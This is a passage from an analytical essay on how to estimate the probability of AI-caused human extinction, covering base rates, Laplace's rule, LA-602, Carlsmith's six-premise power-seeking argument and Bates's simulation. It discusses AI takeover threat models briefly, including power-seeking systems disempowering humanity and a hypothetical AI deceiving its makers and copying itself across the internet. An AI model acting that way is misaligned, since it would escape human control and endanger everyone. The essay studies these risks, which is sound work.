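Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI differs from other subjects only in the degree to which it lacks comparable past cases. Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that many serious risks lack clear precedents. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, but governments still have to judge whether the next crisis will lead to their use. She also cited a Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February.

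The example shows that careful people can get useful numbers out of confusing evidence, but not that they can do so for extinction. Everyone could see the Russian troops, and the answer came within weeks. *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, a draft essay, points out that Tetlock's research tested forecasts of near-term events that people thought between about 5% and 95% likely. Estimates of the chance of extinction over ten years or a century cover longer periods than he tested, and often fall outside that range of probabilities too.

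The premise about theory is harder to dispute, and a comment at AI Snake Oil strengthens it. Asteroids arrive whatever people do, so astronomers can calculate the danger assuming that nobody intervenes. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make their products controllable as part of ordinary development, so it is unclear what "nobody intervenes" would mean. A forecaster can get round this by giving two estimates, one for a world with a particular law and one without it. A government would need both anyway, since the difference between them is the law's estimated effect.

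Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, published on Astral Codex Ten, compares a coin known to be fair with one suspected of being biased in an unknown direction. The right credence in heads is 50% for both. Alexander concludes that a probability expresses the balance between outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it should ask. He agrees that people should hold estimates about AI more lightly than estimates about elections.

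This is a good defence of giving a probability for AI risk, but a weaker defence of basing a law on it, because a government has to ask Alexander's second question, and for AI the answer is that the evidence is thin. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Friedman and Zeckhauser, who argue that two identical estimates can justify different policies when one has a sounder basis or when reasonable people disagree less about it.

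The political premise is the most open to dispute. A ban on open models restricts developers, but an uncontrolled AI would endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Those people could also reasonably reject the belief that the technology is safe enough. Governments don't usually let a company open a nuclear power station just because its neighbours can't calculate the chance of an accident. Narayanan and Kapoor say the burden of evidence falls on those who want restrictions, so they leave aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the danger. That is a view about who should bear the risk while the evidence is poor, and someone could accept everything they say about forecasting and still put the burden of evidence on the companies.

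### What happens when nobody gives a number

Hickman mainly argued that people make claims about the future anyway, and that putting them in words leaves their meaning unclear. "Unlikely" might mean 30% to one official and 2% to another. With numbers, experts can compare their views and change them in public, and everyone else can see who keeps being wrong about AI's progress. A good record of forecasting progress would still be only indirect evidence of good judgement about extinction.

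Numbers also make mistakes easier to catch, as one of Hickman's examples unintentionally shows. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, which they give a 1% chance. A 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times their original total. These three beliefs contradict each other, but nobody would have noticed if the person had said "extremely unlikely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" instead.

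A related reply is that a government that refuses to estimate a risk still acts as if it had an estimate. Suppose a law would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. If *p* is the chance of the disaster without the law, the expected saving is half of *p* × $1 trillion, which exceeds the cost when *p* is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the law purely because of its cost is acting as if *p* were lower than that. But such a decision shows only whether the implied estimate is above or below 0.2%, and it doesn't show even that if the government rejects the law because it doubts the law would work or thinks it unjust. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments chose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, which avoids some of these choices but not all.

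Their own essay contains some unstated estimates. They say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, a forecast backed by no more data than the ones they criticise. They also mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%. They consider that about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which suggests they would reserve the label for people at around 0.015% or below. Several readers at AI Snake Oil objected that if nobody can know the risk, nobody can know that it is low.

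Alexander had already made this objection to the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued that people should press ahead with AI because nobody can foresee the effects of such a radical technology and extinction is just one distant possibility among many. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Not knowing what to expect wouldn't reassure anyone. Listing a hundred things the aliens might do wouldn't make the chance of an attack 1%, because those things need not be equally likely.

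Alexander's own rule for total ignorance, a credence of 50%, has the same weakness, because the result depends on how the outcomes are divided. The rule treats "AI kills everyone" and "AI does not" as equally likely. Splitting the second into "AI takes over but people survive" and "people stay in control" would lower the first to a third. Alexander doesn't think anyone is that ignorant about AI, since people at least know that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. How far such knowledge should lower an estimate depends on which past cases are a fair comparison. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* argues that ignorance does rule out extreme confidence in either outcome.

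### Why a credence should not be exactly 0 or 1

*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a sceptical essay, argues that because humanity has never gone extinct, any estimate of the threat from technology "ought to start from zero". That is a reasonable place to start if "zero" means a very low number. But a credence of exactly 0 or 1 expresses complete certainty, so if "zero" is meant literally, no evidence could change the estimate.

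To take account of new evidence, a person multiplies the odds on a claim by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999. Evidence 100 times more likely if the claim is true raises these to 100 to 999, a credence of about 9%. A second, independent piece of evidence just as strong raises it to about 91%. Someone who starts at zero has odds of 0 to 1, and 0 multiplied by 100 is still 0, so no evidence could raise their credence, even AI systems seizing every power station on Earth. Similarly, no evidence could lower a credence of 1, because the odds against the claim are zero.

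Some forecasting competitions use the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. As that probability approaches zero, the score falls towards minus infinity, so giving zero probability to a single event that then happens outweighs any number of good predictions.

Some philosophers hold that a rational person must give every possibility a probability above zero. Hájek mentions the awkward result that a person who is 99.9% sure that a certain sentence rules the universe can count as rational, while one who gives the idea zero probability cannot. Isaac Levi, among others, rejected the requirement. Even if it is accepted, it helps very little with AI, because a probability of one in a trillion satisfies it as well as one in ten.

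### What the numbers are good for

Tim Harford, an economist who writes for the Financial Times, asked in September 2026 why people make forecasts. Some want to make conversation, get attention or build a reputation. In one old story, King Louis XI of France meant to execute an astrologer, who saved himself by predicting that his own death would come three days before the king's. Only some forecasts are meant to inform decisions, and even an accurate one may fail to do so. Harford describes a computer manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want it in mainframes, which the company made, or in laptops and game consoles. He wonders whether exchanging p(doom) estimates is a way to start the serious conversations about AI or to avoid them.

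The numbers are most useful when they lead people to ask why their estimates differ. If one researcher says 1% and another says 30%, each can explain which step they think the other has misjudged and say in advance what would change their mind. Harford finds some promise in a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of losses from AI that range from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller losses, and from these they may learn something about the forecasts of larger ones.

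A rough credence can also be enough for a decision. Someone who thinks the risk is between 1% and 30% has reason to support the $1 billion law described above, since the whole range is above 0.2%. Someone whose range is 0.01% to 10% can't decide this way, because the range includes values on both sides of 0.2%, and picking the midpoint would only hide that.

More exact uses are hard to defend. Alexander cites research in which superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, were more accurate when they said 23% than when they rounded to 20%. But they had practised on questions with known answers, and nobody has had that practice with extinction, so a change from 10% to 12% in somebody's p(doom) may reflect only mood. Putting a p(doom) next to the calculated risk from asteroids is also misleading, because it implies that both were measured. Any figure calculated from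 a p(doom), such as a number of expected deaths, is no more reliable than the p(doom) itself.

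## Base rates from natural extinction and earlier technologies

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked on a textbook with a team that expected to finish in about two years. One member recalled that around 40% of similar teams had given up, and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The book ended up taking eight years. Kahneman called forecasting from similar cases the outside view. The forecaster starts with the base rate, which is how often similar cases have turned out a certain way, and considers the details of the case only afterwards.

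The hard part is choosing the reference class, the set of cases that count as similar. AI is a new technology, the subject of a doom warning, and perhaps a future rival to humanity, and each description gives a different base rate. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that past cases can't settle the main unknowns about AI, these classes can show which estimates need strong evidence from elsewhere.

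Even a large reference class may contain nothing close to an extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extended a trend found in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that kills everyone, and got a chance of 3 in a billion over the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the trend held over a thousandfold range of deaths and had to be extended over a further ten-millionfold range. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the estimate would be at least 1,000 times smaller. A similar count of deaths from AI would probably also give a tiny risk, but only for today's AI systems.

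### Natural extinction

Human beings have existed for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used that fact to limit the risk from all natural causes combined, including any that nobody has thought of. If the chance of extinction is *μ* in every year, the chance of surviving *t* years is

*e*^(−*μt*)

If the risk of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000 per year, humanity would have had only about one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had one chance in ten, so the true risk is probably below that. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the second limit falls to 1 in 870,000. Over a century, the three limits come to about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The actual risk could be far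 below all of them.

Other evidence is consistent with a low natural extinction rate. The highest fossil-based estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is about two extinctions per million species per year, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen every 17,000 years, which is close to the highest ceiling on natural extinction risk, but they don't necessarily threaten extinction. The most severe eruption of the past two million years came 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

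The method works only for dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history. Nobody had nuclear weapons for the first 199,900 years, so surviving those years is no evidence that nuclear weapons are safe or dangerous. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that even if only one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their highest ceiling.

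Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade equals over 1% a year, nearly 150 times the same ceiling. The two figures are compatible because our ancestors never faced AI. But anyone who accepts his estimate must think that almost all of today's extinction risk is human-made, and the evidence for that can't come from the fossil record.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer met in Berkeley to discuss atomic bombs. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that a bomb would create heat never before seen on Earth. He wondered whether it could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to make more of them fuse, until the reaction had spread around the world.

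Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes Compton's recollection that he would rather have accepted Nazi slavery than run a chance of ending humanity. New calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that the fire could not spread. Hans Bethe, who later led the theorists at the Los Alamos laboratory, had never thought it could. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus.

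The best-known version of the argument is in a secret report, LA-602, that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that nuclear burning can spread only if the hot air gains energy faster than it loses it. The air gains energy from fusion, because two fusing nitrogen nuclei can throw out a fast particle that heats the nuclei around it. It loses energy through electrons, which pick up some of this energy and give it off as X-rays. The X-rays escape because air is transparent to them.

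When Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were unsure of a quantity, they erred on the side of overstating the danger. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide hard enough. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at more than 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. But a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air over 50 metres in radius to that temperature. That would take the energy from splitting more than 1,000 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, whereas the first test bomb split about one kilogram.

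LA-602 still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory made those measurements in the 1950s, and Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion was even less likely than LA-602 had assumed.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. LA-602 contains no such figure. It compares rates of energy gain and loss but does not estimate how likely the comparison is to be wrong.

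This was a false alarm, but the physicists had good reasons for thinking so before the test. Nobody has a similar calculation for AI. Ord also doubts that their checking was good enough, because wartime secrecy ruled out outside review and the scientists wanted their country to have the bomb. In 1954, Los Alamos scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would release the energy of 5 million tonnes of TNT, but it released three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. They had spent much longer on that calculation than on the earlier one, and knew more about fusion by then. Ord thinks a second team should have studied the 1942 problem independently, and a third should have looked for the strongest arguments against going ahead.

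### Warnings that failed and warnings that worked

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. Paul Berg, who had planned such an experiment, led a group that in 1974 asked colleagues to pause the riskiest work. The following year, at a conference at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed to resume most of it under strict containment. Governments later relaxed the rules, and no such epidemic followed. The early caution can't explain why work done under the relaxed rules was also safe, so the original danger was probably small.

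The famine forecasts of the 1960s failed more plainly. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines in that decade killed millions, far fewer than he had forecast. New varieties of wheat and rice had begun to raise harvests across Asia, and India's wheat crop roughly doubled within a few years. Ehrlich was right that the population would keep growing fast, but he badly underestimated how much more food farmers could produce.

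In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland correctly warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the gases. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

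Someone who looked only at outcomes might count ozone depletion among the disasters that never came. Any count of past warnings has this problem, because a successful warning prevents the disaster that would have shown it was right. These examples are also only loosely comparable with AI. Berg feared an epidemic, Ehrlich blamed population growth rather than a technology, and Molina and Rowland did not predict human extinction. Of the four alarms, only Teller's was about a technology that might kill everyone at once.

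### Species that met a more capable one

People who expect a superintelligence to be dangerous often compare humanity's position with that of animals after humans arrived. According to *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*, about 543 vertebrate species have disappeared since 1900. At the rate of the past two million years, about nine of the 29,400 species the study evaluated would die out in 150 years. Most of the species lost since 1900 died out because people hunted them or wanted their land, though people rarely set out to exterminate them.

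The base rate again depends on which species humanity is compared with. The 543 lost species are about 2% of the 29,400, so most vertebrates have survived living alongside people so far, which suggests a low base rate. The rate is very high if the comparison is with other human species, because all of them have died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our own lineage probably drove some of them to extinction.

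Both versions assume that AI systems would pursue aims of their own, that those aims would compete with human needs, and that people could not stop them. But people design AI systems, test them and decide whether to switch them on, whereas gorillas did none of this with human beings. People also live in almost every environment on Earth and can work out what is attacking them. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to overcome both advantages. However, being able to work out what is attacking them would help people much less against a superintelligence.

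We can also compare permanent disempowerment to the situation of the animals that survived. Cattle are numerous because people find them useful, but they have no say in what happens to them.

### Counting technologies with Laplace's rule

The most direct base rate comes from counting earlier technologies, none of which has destroyed humanity. After *n* safe cases, Laplace's rule gives a risk of 1/(*n* + 2) for the next one. Ord used the same rule to estimate the chance that this is the decisive century.

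The rule follows from one assumption, that before the count began, every possible disaster rate *p* between 0 and 1 was equally plausible. The chance of *n* safe cases in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so each rate gets that much weight. The weighted average of *p* is then

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Twenty comparable technologies give 1/22, or 4.5%. A thousand give 1/1,002, or 0.1%. The historical facts are the same in both calculations, and only the idea of what counts as comparable has changed. With round numbers for the size of each class, the results are:

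| Reference class | Cases without disaster | Chance that the next is a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Significant inventions of any kind | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Technologies that transformed whole economies | 20 | 4.5% |
| Weapons that might kill most of humanity (nuclear and biological) | 2 | 25% |
| Machines more intelligent than people | 0 | 50% |

The 50% in the last row comes from the starting assumption alone, with no evidence. Few people would have given the steam engine a 50% chance of ending the world before anyone had built one. Another common starting assumption gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1, which changes the formula to 1/(2*n* + 2). For twenty technologies, the estimate then falls from 4.5% to 2.4%.

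The rule also treats every past case as finished, though nuclear weapons could still cause a catastrophe. And it has no time limit, so the 4.5% is the chance that AI ever causes a disaster.

Averaging several classes doesn't remove the problem. Suppose someone weights the class of 1,000 inventions at 60%, the class of 20 at 30% and the two weapons at 10%. Their average is about 3.9%, and almost two-thirds of it comes from the weapons, the class they trust least.

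### Nobody is left to record an extinction

Anyone who counts the technologies that have wiped out humanity will get zero, however dangerous technology is, because nobody would be alive to count if one had. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that it can make past risks look smaller than they were.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much observer selection bias could distort their own result. If science always took about 200,000 years to develop, every species that studied its own past would find that it had survived at least that long, even if nearly all species like ours died out sooner. A long history would therefore be almost no evidence about the risk of extinction.

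But if science can sometimes develop early, the length of our history is evidence about the risk. Suppose that species typically last 1,000 years and take a million years on average to develop science. Nearly all die out too soon, and the few that succeed do so unusually quickly, typically after about 1,000 years. Their scientists would find a much shorter history than ours do. In the simplest version of this model, the selection effect raises the upper limits on natural risk by less than a factor of two, however slowly science tends to develop. The effect is severe only if science is almost impossible early on and almost certain later. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, partly because some groups in Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

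The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad supports the same reply. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and he survives. He could not have observed any other result, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

The effect seems weaker still for technologies. People could have made the same count of technologies in 1900, so their ability to do so did not depend on surviving nuclear weapons, and the safe cases added since then are real evidence. Smaller disasters also leave survivors who can record them. If new technologies often came close to killing everyone, history should include some that killed a tenth or a half of humanity. The absence of such disasters is less reassuring about a danger with no smaller versions, such as a superintelligence that either stays under control or takes over completely.

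### What past false alarms show

Two writers in Breakthrough Journal (November 2026) claim no expertise in AI, but have spent much of their careers separating the real risks of climate change, nuclear power and ecological collapse from what they see as the environmental movement's apocalyptic claims about technology. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and the remedies are less sweeping than either side supposes. They are sceptical of p(doom) estimates, and want people to examine each supposed route to catastrophe and the assumptions behind it.

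They apply this method to a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, but thought it plausible that AI could secretly make enough powerful greenhouse gases to kill everyone. The two writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also build more warheads. The criticism is fair, though it could equally mean that RAND ruled out nuclear extinction too quickly.

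The famine forecasts support their approach. Ehrlich's figures looked precise but relied on a mistaken assumption about farming that specialists could have challenged. Ozone depletion fits only half of that approach. As they would expect, the remedy was limited, since governments replaced a few gases without giving up refrigerators. But the danger was new, and anyone who judged it by earlier environmental scares would have dismissed a correct warning.

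Suppose people have given twenty warnings of extinction and all have failed. If such warnings came true 10% of the time, the chance of twenty failures in a row would be 0.9^20, or about 12%. At 1% it would be 82%, and at 0.1% it would be 98%. The list is therefore fairly good evidence against a rate of 10% or more, but can barely distinguish 1% from 0.1%. Using it to judge AI also assumes that the warning about AI is like the others, and the best way to check that is to look at why they failed. Two earlier warnings failed for reasons that don't apply to AI. Farmers grew more food than Ehrlich thought possible, and a nuclear bomb could not ignite the atmosphere because hot air loses energy faster than it can gain it from fusion.

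## Estimates built step by step, and the chance that the argument is wrong

Splitting a warning into the separate events it requires helps show why it might fail. A forecaster can then estimate how likely each event is and multiply the estimates. Each estimate has to be a conditional probability, meaning the probability of that event if all the earlier ones have happened. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and trains run late on 20% of all days but on 50% of rainy ones. The chance of rain and late trains on the same day is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. Using the 20% by mistake would give 6%.

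### Carlsmith's six premises

The main example of this method for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He asked how likely it is that by 2070 humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems it can't control. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

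| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
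| 5. This goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith had the most trouble with the third premise. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. But a system only has to avoid seeking power in the situations it actually encounters, and he thought that training against visible power-seeking might help a lot with that. Companies also have reasons not to release a system they distrust. The fourth premise gets a higher figure because it assumes the third. If safe systems are much harder to build and unsafe ones are tempting to use, somebody will probably use an unsafe one. On the fifth, Carlsmith pointed out that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, so damage on that scale would fall far short of ending human control.

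He had limited confidence in the 5% estimate. The lowest inputs he found reasonable gave about 1%, and the highest gave about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He didn't give reasons there or say which premises he had changed, but modest changes are enough to roughly double the total. Raising each of the first five figures by about 15% of its value (from 40% to 46%, for example) has that effect, and so does treating the first two premises as certain, which gives 9.9%. Companies in 2026 already sell AI agents that make and carry out plans, so many readers would put those two premises well above Carlsmith's original 65% and 80%.

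### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president, but Trump won the nomination. As titotal recounts, Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, gave him a 50% chance at each and multiplied the six probabilities.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, uses this forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In a passage quoted in jefftk's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he suggests that Silver judged the later stages by picturing Trump as he looked in 2015, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already won the earlier stages. This makes a large difference to the estimate. If a candidate has a 50% chance of surviving the first stage and, having survived it, an 80% chance at each of the other five, his overall chance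 is 16%.

People also tend to avoid very high probabilities, because 98% sounds overconfident. Someone who gives each of six steps a 90% chance seems to think the outcome very likely, but 0.9⁶ is only 53%. Ten such steps give 35%. To reach 90% overall, six equal steps would each need a probability of 98.3%. A person who refuses to go above 90% at any step can therefore never give a six-step catastrophe more than a 53% chance, whatever the evidence.

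Carlsmith discusses both problems in his report. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises instead of six and gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He also restated the argument in terms of what would have to happen for humanity to be safe. He admitted that these checks were weak, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

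The third part of the charge is that catastrophe could happen without one of the steps. Carlsmith accepts this too, and calls his figure a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2, or release one by accident. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes a route that could avoid premise 4. Competition might push people to hand over one decision after another to AI, because firms that kept humans in charge would be slower and more expensive. Humanity could lose control that way without AI first doing $1 trillion of damage.

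Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points for power-seeking routes outside his premises, which may be too little. His estimate implies about a 95% chance that at least one of his six steps fails. Even a 5% chance of catastrophe by other routes in those cases would add nearly five points and almost double his total.

Multiplying the conditional probabilities is still valid, because their product is exactly the probability that all the steps happen. The errors come from the numbers people put in and from treating a single route as the only one.

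### Stories that hide their steps

A person who skips the breakdown and asks "Will AI destroy us?" can make the opposite mistake. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability. That can't be right, because a break that follows an invasion is still a break. The invasion made the story easier to believe by supplying a reason for the break, even though it was one more thing that had to happen.

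Accounts of AI catastrophe are open to the same error. A story in which a machine deceives its makers, copies itself across the internet and builds a weapon becomes more convincing but less likely with each added detail. Carlsmith wrote that his own argument seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and that visions of the future of this kind are generally wrong.

Sempere (2023), in *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, argues that when a careful breakdown gives a low answer, the method may be at fault, or the catastrophe may really need many things to happen. He objects to people who consider only the first explanation, and would give each some probability. For example, he separates AI causing a big catastrophe from that catastrophe killing everyone. The first doesn't automatically lead to the second, and a forecaster who treats them as one event may never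 ask what could prevent the second. titotal makes a similar point about elections. Long campaigns really do eliminate most outsiders, and a forecaster who ignored the stages would have overrated earlier candidates who briefly led the polls, such as Herman Cain.

Breaking an argument into steps can also produce a high estimate of catastrophe. Suppose someone argues that humanity will survive only if six separate efforts all succeed, and gives each a 90% chance. Multiplying the chances, which made catastrophe look less likely before, now puts survival at 53% and catastrophe at 47%. Anyone offered such a list should ask whether each item is necessary. If one effort could make up for the failure of another, 47% is too high, just as Carlsmith's 5% is too low if catastrophe could happen without one of his steps.

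### What happens when the inputs are uncertain

Carlsmith gave one number for each premise, but he could have defended a range. The health economist Alex Bates tried to account for this uncertainty in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a competition on AI forecasts. Bates estimated how likely artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person at most mental work, is to escape control and cause a catastrophe. Unlike Carlsmith, he set no 2070 deadline and assumed that people do build such a system. He asked 42 people interested in existential risk for a probability at each of six steps, adapted from Carlsmith's. Multiplying the average answer at each step gave 18.7%.

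Bates then ran a simulation using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the question of why we see no aliens. A computer picked one answer at random for each step, usually from different people, and multiplied the answers together. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher.

The low results are common because one low estimate makes the whole product low, and no high estimate can raise it again. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%. Adding a step that is certain leaves the total at 1.3%, because no probability can exceed 100%. Bates thinks people miss this because in most of life good and bad days balance out. A worker who makes few parts on Monday can make more on Tuesday, but later steps can't make an unlikely chain of events likely again.

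Bates summarised the 5,000 results with a geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. He took the geometric mean of the odds and converted it back into a probability, which gave his headline estimate of 1.6%. The ordinary arithmetic mean of the results was about 9.65%, so the choice of average alone changes the answer by a factor of about six.

### Which average a decision needs

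Suppose a driver is about to take a lorry over a bridge. Half of the bridges of this type have a defect that gives them a 20% chance of collapsing under the lorry. The others have a 0.2% chance. The driver can't tell which kind this one is. The arithmetic mean of the two risks is 10.1%, and the geometric mean, calculated from the odds as Bates did, is about 2.2%.

If 1,000 drivers cross 1,000 such bridges, about 100 of the 500 defective bridges and one of the 500 sound ones will collapse, for a total of about 101. The arithmetic mean gives that number, while the geometric mean gives only 22. A driver deciding now whether to cross, or how much to pay for insurance, should therefore use 10.1%. Anyone who must make one decision about AI without knowing which risk is the true one should likewise use the arithmetic mean.

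Bates's own results show that 1.6% can't be the overall probability. If 5% of the cases carry a risk of at least 50%, those cases alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points (0.05 × 0.5).

The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% is also less dramatic than it looks. Bates had used the geometric method for the average at each step as well. Compared with the arithmetic mean, it pushes high averages up and low ones down. It therefore raised the averages for steps that most people thought likely, and lowered the average of the final products, which were mostly small. With arithmetic means at each step, the first calculation gives 9.74%, almost exactly the mean of the simulations. This is no coincidence. If two uncertain probabilities *p* and *q* vary independently,

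average of (*p* × *q*) = (average of *p*) × (average of *q*)

Uncertainty about the inputs spreads the possible answers out, but by itself it does not lower their arithmetic mean.

The mean estimate is higher when the inputs rise and fall together than when they vary independently. Suppose half of the people asked give each of two steps a 90% chance, and the other half give each step 10%. The first group's product is 81% and the second group's is 1%, so the average is 41%. Mixing the answers at random, as Bates's simulation did, also creates pairs in which one step is 90% and the other is 10%, and the average drops to 25%. Bates called this a major weakness of his method. It probably matters for AI, since a person who thinks AI systems will be hard to align may well also think they will be hard to stop.

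Bates conceded that people could argue about whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds. He cared more about the spread of results than about any average, and here he has a point. If the driver can have the bridge inspected first, it matters a great deal that the risk is either 20% or 0.2% instead of 10.1% for every bridge. Bates accordingly wants funders to spend more on finding out whether AI risk is high or low. But the spread in his results comes from disagreement among 42 people, and research may not settle that disagreement as neatly as an inspector finds a crack. (Some forecasters prefer a geometric mean for combining different people's forecasts, which is a separate problem.)

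### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these calculations assume that the list of steps is roughly right. Ord, who worked on the method that Bates borrowed, had earlier considered what to do when the list may be wrong. His 2008 paper with Hillerbrand and Sandberg, *Probing the Improbable*, argues that a risk report gives the probability of a disaster given that the report's argument is sound, not the overall probability of the disaster.

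Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. The disaster can happen in two ways that never overlap, with a sound argument or with an unsound one, so its probability is the sum of the two:

P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*)

The chance that two things both happen is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Applying this to each part gives

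P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

where the upright bar means "given". The report supplies only P(*X* | *A*). The reader has to judge the other numbers.

Ord and his colleagues tested the rule on particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that a collider could create a black hole, or a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Suppose a safety report puts the risk of such a disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks that even if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is only one in a thousand. Then

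P(*X*) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

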